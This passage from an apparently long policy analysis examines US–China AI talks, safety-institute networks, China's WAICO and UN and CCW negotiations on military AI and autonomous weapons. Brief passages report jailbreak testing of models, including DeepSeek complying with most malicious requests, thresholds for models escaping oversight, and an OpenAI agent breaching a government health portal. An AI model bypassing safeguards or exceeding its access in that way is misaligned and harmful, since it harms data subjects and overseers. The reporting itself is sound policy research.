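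Finally, the AI talks demanded nothing of China and gave it standing as one of two leading powers. In the nuclear talks, by contrast, Washington was asking China to reveal more about its arsenal, so Beijing may have welcomed a reason to stop.

The case therefore supports the limited conclusion that a state can object strongly to one policy and keep cooperating on another if cooperating requires little of it and it benefits from the meeting itself. China did the same in Geneva, where it attended the AI talks and protested against American restrictions there. The Shenzhen summit took place, but this does not show that the dispute left the AI talks unharmed. There has been no public sign of the working-level session, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the chip controls delayed it.

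Export controls may do more damage to the talks if the agenda grows. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends discussing the controls separately, so that the dispute over them doesn't block agreement on narrow technical risks. This should work for warnings and testing methods. It would be much harder for a cap on the computing power used in training, because both negotiations would then concern the same chips. China would be accepting a cap while the United States worked to keep it below that cap, and could reasonably suspect that the cap was meant to preserve the American lead.

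Officials in Washington have given China grounds for that suspicion. Bessent said on 20 November that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times, described much the same policy when he concluded that the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

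### Governments outside the talks

India, the European Union and Russia are not part of the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump has encouraged the idea that the two leading powers can manage without them by saying that the United States is first in AI and China second. If he is right about their lead, the two could form a minimal coalition by themselves.

Outsiders had little to oppose in the September texts, because the AI dialogue creates no rights or duties. If the "joint guardrails" turned into rules on who may train the largest models, India could repeat its complaint against the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have few places to raise that complaint, because the G20 is one of the forums where India, the EU and Russia sit with the United States and China, and Washington doesn't want the G20 to govern AI.

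The European Union needs an invitation less than India does because it already regulates general-purpose models that companies offer in its market. This gives it some influence over American and Chinese developers whatever their governments decide, but not over models that a laboratory or an army keeps for itself.

Russia was in Shenzhen, but the three-way declaration there did not cover AI. Russia belongs to WAICO, the AI organization that China founded in July, which gives it a forum with one of the two powers. Sputnik reported Bessent's speech without criticizing the two-power arrangement. One news item is weak evidence of Moscow's views, but the Kremlin would have had reason not to object publicly, since it had just gained a place in the nuclear talks.

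Official reactions are clearest among the middle powers, several of which are trying to stay on good terms with both sides. The prime ministers of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders right after the Shenzhen summit, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Both countries had just signed a declaration on AI supply chains under Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to reduce dependence on China. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, while Singapore emphasized cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

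Australia has reason to want its own direct channel to other governments. In 2026 it reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under the September agreement, the United States would have had no duty to tell Australia about the breach, and it might not have told China. An autonomous agent can cause harm in any country with an internet connection, so a channel between the two countries with the most advanced developers will exclude many of the countries likely to be harmed.

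The rivalry has affected outsiders more than the safety talks have. The November chip rules restrict what data centers in other countries may rent to Chinese customers. On 20 November Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. Countries that hoped to gain influence by hosting such centers may have lost that chance.

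### How far the talks meet Jervis's conditions

The talks do not yet meet Jervis's first condition, that the great powers want a regulated environment. Trump said on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither side in such a contest has much wish to stop, especially the one that is behind.

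The second condition, that each side believes the other values mutual security, is also only weakly met. Before the Shenzhen summit, Trump claimed that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *China has no guardrails*). But China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control their political content. If Trump doesn't know about these assessments, or doesn't count them as guardrails, he has little reason to expect Chinese restraint.

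The third condition is that no major power believes expansion is its best route to security. Bessent's argument that American laboratories must keep their lead is close to that belief, although keeping a lead is not the same as racing to superintelligence. The most progress has been on the fourth condition, that states see uncontrolled competition as damaging to themselves. Governments now have real incidents to discuss, and Trump no longer dismisses the danger entirely.

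Sceptics can point to the slow pace of the talks. The two countries agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, discussed a second round in August 2024, agreed to "launch" a dialogue in May 2026 and announced its establishment in September. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) had similarly predicted in May that the two governments would manage tensions without resolving the conflicts behind them.

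An incident channel can work even between governments that fully intend to keep racing, so the hopeful reading doesn't depend on Jervis's conditions. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is probably a Stag Hunt, since neither government gains if terrorists in the other country get one. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing recommend starting with preventing misuse by non-state actors, which was also the first aim Bessent named in May. Habits of cooperation formed in that work could give each side some evidence about the other's intentions.

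Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modeled on an agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow in scope, and both sides find them useful. The naval talks are only partly encouraging as a model, because China suspended them during the kind of crisis in which the two countries might have needed them. The suspension began in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and lasted until 2024.

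On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right that a promise to exchange views and a channel that had not opened by mid-November do not amount to a security regime, since neither side has given anything up. The hopeful reading is a prediction that would be easy to test. The two governments could name the officials who will answer the line and publish a common definition of an incident without either side slowing its AI development.

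Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them an early chance to do so. It may get harder afterwards, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and a new Congress takes office that month, with Democrats signaling that they will press for stricter chip controls. Trump has two years left in office. The Geneva talks ended with the administration that began them, and the new talks depend even more on the two presidents' personal relationship.

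## An AI safety network without China, and the organization China founded

The United States was working with other governments on AI safety well before Trump and Xi agreed to open an incident channel. In 2024 it helped launch a network of public bodies that test AI models. China has never belonged to that network, and in July 2026 it founded its own organization, WAICO, which the United States has not joined. Neither group is a security regime, because neither requires its members to show restraint. But both aim to shape how governments judge and use AI, and each lacks one of the two leading AI powers.

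### The network and its tests

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study what advanced models can do and how they fail. It usually cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 by agencies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

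The network's mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), sets four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. It mentions joint tests and sharing the results of national tests "as appropriate", so members did not commit to sharing results they preferred to withhold.

The members have run three joint testing exercises. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, on academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up the same test could change the score.

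The second exercise, in 2025, tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. The languages included Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although neither China nor India belonged to the network. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

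The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The institutes treated it mainly as a way to learn how to test agents. All three exercises therefore revealed more about the tests than about which models are dangerous.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) that February, and in June the Trump administration had turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name probably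 made it easier for the United States to stay, though the British government did not give that as a reason.

The network still has the same ten members. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and bring out a model's best performance. The last of these matters because a careless tester can make a capable model look weak. The members plan to work on agents next.

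### Why China is not a member

The network's founders published no reason for leaving China out. The network grew out of a statement on safety science that ten governments and the European Union adopted at a leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024. China was not part of that session, and it had no single institute that could have joined when the network began.

China has since created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its main task is to represent Chinese work on AI safety abroad, and it has no regulatory powers.

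Other Chinese bodies handle AI safety within China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the security assessments for public chatbots. A national standards committee published a framework for AI safety in September 2024 and, a year later, a revised version that covers loss of human control as well as political content. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, set its own danger thresholds for frontier models. It tested a range of models and reported that none had crossed its red lines.

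China therefore has people who could take part in the network's technical work. The lack of a Chinese institute explained China's absence much better in 2024 than it does now, two years later. The more likely reason now is that the United States regards Chinese AI as a security threat and sees no advantage in teaching Chinese evaluators how it tests AI.

### The summit declarations

The institutes came out of a series of AI summits to which China was usually invited. Only the first and latest of the resulting declarations were signed by all three of the United States, China and India.

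| Summit text | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

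At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Their declaration did not commit them to any particular test or limit. On the second day, the hosts met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to agree on testing models before release.

The Seoul ministers went further than Bletchley by agreeing to help identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could give real help in making a chemical or biological weapon or could escape human oversight. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

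The Paris hosts shifted the emphasis from catastrophic risk to access, jobs, sustainability and AI in the public interest. About sixty governments, including China and India, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy regulation. Britain, by contrast, complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security.

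About ninety countries and organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. It deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives are voluntary. Kratsios told delegates in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it did not set up any global governance.

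Between 2023 and 2026, the summits dropped the warning of catastrophe and the work on thresholds. The final texts don't make clear which government asked for what, and France and India had their own reasons to emphasize development over danger. Weaker language on safety also doesn't guarantee more signatures, since in Paris Washington objected to regulation and to shared rules. The three countries finally agreed on one text again because it committed them to almost nothing.

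### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the same conference, the Chinese government released a plan for governing AI worldwide, which calls the technology an international public good, according to Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai.

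Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO has four aims: to make AI available to everyone, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and to address AI's risks together. Its functions include matching members that need AI products with members that supply them, providing training, supporting open-source models, and coordinating national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Article 3 limits WAICO's work to civilian AI, which leaves military AI to other forums.

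Safety is one of WAICO's several aims, but Magliveras mentions no article that gives members specific safety duties, such as testing models before release, reporting accidents, admitting inspectors or limiting what their companies build. Members could add such rules later, and Magliveras thinks WAICO might be able to issue binding principles without a new treaty.

WAICO's Council, which includes all members, makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide. They first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) A single member therefore cannot block a decision as it could under a strict consensus rule, and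 China has no formal veto.

The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. If the organization had only three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and both would have to agree. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. A member can leave with a year's notice.

China's influence will probably depend more on what it pays for than on votes. Members contribute on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how the world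 uses AI without any formal authority. A ministry whose staff trained in China, on Chinese open-source models, may well adopt Chinese standards without a vote.

WAICO's first steps were modest. A commentary by CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, had urged it to start with climate modeling, disaster response and farming because these cause little political trouble. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat also condemned what he described as American and Israeli use of AI in war, although WAICO's mandate is civilian.

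### Who joined, and why India probably stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 signatories, made up of the 29 founders and eight states that signed two weeks later. The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Kenya. The eight later signatories were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records their signatures on 30 and 31 July.

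The number has since reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a report on the Russian business news site Клерк.ру. It gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, though this may be the date for Russia alone.

No G7 member or EU country has signed, and neither has India. WAICO is open to every state, so China has not excluded India the way the founders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty excluded it from nuclear-weapon status. The Indian government does not appear to have explained its decision, but several reasons are plausible. India has joined the American-led Pax Silica (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). It has an unresolved border dispute with China, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. India also wants to speak for developing countries on AI, which it did as host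 in New Delhi, and it would have less claim to do so as one of dozens of members in an organization based in Shanghai.

India, the country most likely to become the third large AI power, belongs to neither the institutes' network nor the organization China founded. It did, however, announce its own AI safety institute in January 2025, and the network planned to meet at India's summit.

### The American and European responses

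The United States responded to WAICO mainly by pressuring other countries. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The draft warned that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own," according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The draft did not name China. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, was the only country known to have joined both groups.

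The State Department would not comment on the draft, and Reuters could not establish whether or when Washington would send it. Fortune's *US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026) described its purpose as depriving China of chips, models and minerals. The political scientist Ian Bremmer supported Pax Silica but doubted the ultimatum. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he pointed out that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States and cannot be sure that Trump's policies will last.

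China, by contrast, invited the United States to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made the call shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The invitation carried little risk for China, since Washington was very unlikely to accept and its refusal would make China look more open than the United States.

In October the news outlet Rapporteur reported that China had offered the European Commission a place in WAICO and that the Commission had told EU governments about the offer. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied receiving any formal invitation. According to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*, he said the EU already worked on AI risks with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, and had its own rules in the AI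 Act. Both accounts could be true if China's offer was informal.

Regnier also mentioned Pax Silica. The Commission signed its declaration for the EU in June, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Tao, in Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The declaration is not legally binding, so Europe has sided with the US without taking on any specific obligation.

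### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN is a forum that excludes no country. In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution there on safe and trustworthy AI. In July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI through resolution 79/325, again without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in July 2026.

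The United States no longer supported the panel by the time the Assembly appointed it in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how states govern AI. Because the Assembly decides by majority, the United States could not block the panel. Two American and two Chinese experts sit on it.

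In this case the United States, the established power, objects to an institution that China, the rising power, supports. Washington's opposition limits what the UN bodies can achieve, since American companies build many of the most capable models. But the resolution gives the panel no authority over those companies anyway. Magliveras writes that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI. The overreach Washington fears would require a decision by states, and no such decision has been proposed.

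WAICO's founders present it as supporting the UN. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras, who is more suspicious, asks whether the UN could ignore any rules WAICO managed to write, and mentions the view that China will use the organization to influence debates in New York and Geneva. With 38 signatories, WAICO would start with almost a fifth of the General Assembly's members.

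### Does exclusion produce rival institutions?

A common argument against small clubs is that a power left out of one will build another. WAICO seems to fit this pattern. China was not in the institutes' network in November 2024, and it proposed its own organization eight months later. A Chinese institute quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an inclusive Chinese path with an American one built on export controls and exclusive small groups.

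The order of events is weaker evidence that the network led China to found WAICO when earlier events are included. SESEC traces WAICO to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, more than a year before the network existed and two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. China already wanted an AI order based on national sovereignty, with the UN at its center, so the network could not have caused that ambition, although it may have strengthened it.

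WAICO also does different work from the network. It trains officials, matches suppliers with buyers and promotes open-source software, whereas a body meant to replace what the network denied China would probably test frontier models. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a safety institute is the association presented in Paris, and its organizers wanted contact with foreign institutes rather than a separate bloc.

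Other countries' behavior suggests that exclusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to found or join another organization. India is also outside the network, but it has neither founded a rival nor joined China's organization. Kenya is a founding member of both the network and WAICO. The United States created Pax Silica in December 2025 although no comparable group had excluded it. Powerful states like to lead institutions, and they often found them even when they haven't been excluded from others.

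China's exclusion from technology explains WAICO better than its exclusion from the network does. American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, a year before Xi's initiative. WAICO's promise of a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI responds directly to those controls, as did Xi's warning in Shanghai against stretching national security too far. The promise also appeals to countries that were never candidates for the network but worry about losing access to chips and models. Even this explanation is hard to separate from China's ambition, because its AI industry and the American effort to restrain it grew at the same time.

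The American-led group, Pax Silica, and the Chinese-led group, WAICO, became direct competitors when Washington drafted its demand that countries choose between them. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes them as competing world orders. Kazakhstan had seen no need to choose. A state that joins both can carry information and compromises between them, but it would lose that role if the United States carried out its threat.

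### Is a small group of friends better?

The first argument for keeping the network small is the need for secrecy. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires questions and answers that would help a weapon builder. In a piece that AISI summarizes, Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but withholding such details, along with material on cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. Governments will share these only with partners they trust, if at all. Late in 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies would hardly have allowed if Chinese officials had taken part.

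Most of the network's work, however, is not secret. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed after a meeting in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, estimate the uncertainty and check the transcripts for errors. The members could not agree on how much evaluators should disclose. Chinese researchers can read all of this, and discussing it with them beforehand would have been no more dangerous. The sensitive tests took place between two members, so the need for trust justified a group even smaller than the network.

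Speed is a second advantage, though the record is mixed. The founders launched the network in San Francisco only six months after their statement in Seoul. They then took more than a year and a half to finish a first guide, even though they had no serious political disagreement about the methods it covered. China would probably have slowed them further, since each side would have looked for hidden motives in the other's choice of tests. Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's agreement within a year of the organization being proposed, but the agreement leaves the difficult rules for later.

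On the other hand, separate groups can produce separate standards. The network is writing guidance on evaluation, China's standards committee has its own framework, and WAICO's mandate includes technical standards. A developer that sells in Kenya might one day have to pass two sets of tests. Duplication can also be useful, because two teams that test a model differently may catch each other's mistakes. The drawbacks are mostly hypothetical so far, since WAICO has not published a standard. They would become serious if the United States and China tried to agree on a limit and had no common way to measure whether a model exceeded it.

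The more pressing weakness is that the network has no influence over Chinese models. Its members can test those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can download and run them. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI could publish the result and warn users, but it had no working relationship it could use to get the fault fixed, and Beijing had reason to dismiss a report from a rival government.

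Even this access may not last. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it imposed them, the network's members could test those models only with China's permission. Chinese evaluators would face the same obstacle with American companies' closed models.

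## Military AI: summit declarations, UN votes and the consensus rule

WAICO and the UN's new AI bodies leave out military AI. Governments discuss it in other forums, where a state that objects can decline to endorse a voluntary declaration, block a decision in a body that works by consensus, or vote against a resolution and lose. Russia, an established power, has objected most persistently, and the United States joined it in 2025.

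Much of the dispute concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after a person activates them, without anyone approving the strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Military AI also includes software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets to commanders.

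### Four voluntary texts

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review new AI weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their service life and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The revision removed a call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

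The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a short call to action that encouraged states to write national strategies and principles. The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a more detailed blueprint, which covered risk assessments and human control over nuclear weapons. The hosts of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, offered about twenty principles, including clear chains of command, human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. None of these texts is legally binding or provides for verification.

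| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the principles, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Some delegates said strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

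The United States had explained its general view at the UN three months earlier. It voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025 after voting for a similar one in 2024, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The American delegation said the text risked starting down a path toward "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The United States was objecting to what the resolution might lead to more than to its contents, since it only urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting.

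China gave no detailed reason for turning down the Seoul blueprint. It may have disliked more specific rules that American allies had drafted, since it had endorsed the vaguer text in The Hague and generally wants the UN to lead on such questions. The blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons was probably not the main obstacle, because Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden in Lima two months after the Seoul summit.

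India attended the summits but endorsed none of the texts. It has argued at the UN that autonomous weapons should be handled under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and that parallel processes would weaken its work. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, held a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia also prefers the CCW, where both countries have a veto, and says existing humanitarian law is enough.

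### How one state can block the CCW

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, which have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They make decisions by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes.

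The veto also applies to procedure. Members must agree on an agenda and on who may attend before they can discuss a weapon, and then on every sentence of the final report. A government can use any of these steps to delay a rule it dislikes without having to argue against it.

Russia did this at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November 2026. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia objected on the first day to observers attending, including the European Union and civil society groups, so the members had to cancel some official meetings and continue informally. On Thursday the Russian delegation demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Russia had used a similar tactic in March 2022, when it refused to accept the agenda of an expert meeting.

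These delays also affected work outside the debate on autonomous weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well members follow the existing rules, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty had some reason for optimism before the conference. In early September, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a text defining autonomous weapons, which AFP described as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The experts did not decide whether an eventual instrument should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Review Conference open negotiations on a binding one.

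Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Red Cross and campaign groups wanted to finish in one year, and the United States suggested five. France sought a compromise combining binding and nonbinding provisions.

The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports support the main points.

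The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which most members supported. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol", both in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework to which members attach protocols.

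During the night the majority made several concessions. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft still committed members to "negotiate" and to include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been cut. The meeting ended at about a quarter to five.

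Under the final text, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend a legal form for it. Nakamitsu stressed that a binding protocol remains possible, but the members must adopt any instrument by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028, as either could in 2026.

Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible, but diplomats involved in the talks said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the discussions while American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States did not need to be as stubborn, because each concession to Russia also brought the text closer to what Washington wanted.

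Russia could have rejected even the final text. It may have accepted because a complete failure would have encouraged the majority to write a treaty elsewhere. An objector that wants to prevent binding rules does better to keep weak talks going than to end them, as long as its opponents stay in them. One diplomat from a country that wants new rules called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

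This time China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, as was Iran, according to Antena 3. China may be able to side with the majority on the principle and still keep almost everything its own forces might use. In earlier CCW papers it proposed banning only a very narrow group of weapons, including only systems that nobody can switch off once they have started, which few armies would want.

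The conference took place in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, after which Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. American officials in Geneva said the two leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. But the United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty on the subject, which is another reason to treat Bessent's claim cautiously.

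### Majority votes at the UN

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Disarmament resolutions go first to its First Committee, where every UN member can vote, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December. Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed every year since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series on military AI that began in 2024.

The table gives results from the full General Assembly, except for the first military AI resolution, where it gives the committee vote that the UN reported in *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 results come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

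| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstaining | States opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
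| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because the totals depend partly on which countries are present. In 2024, the yes vote rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly, which *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes to five countries that voted yes only in the Assembly.

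The United States supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one in 2025. India moved the other way. It voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. China abstained on autonomous weapons each time and voted against none of the resolutions in the table.

The nuclear resolution demanded that humans keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, including Britain, France and the United States, which had already publicly promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. These three were probably unwilling to let the Assembly make demands about their nuclear forces, even one they say they already meet.

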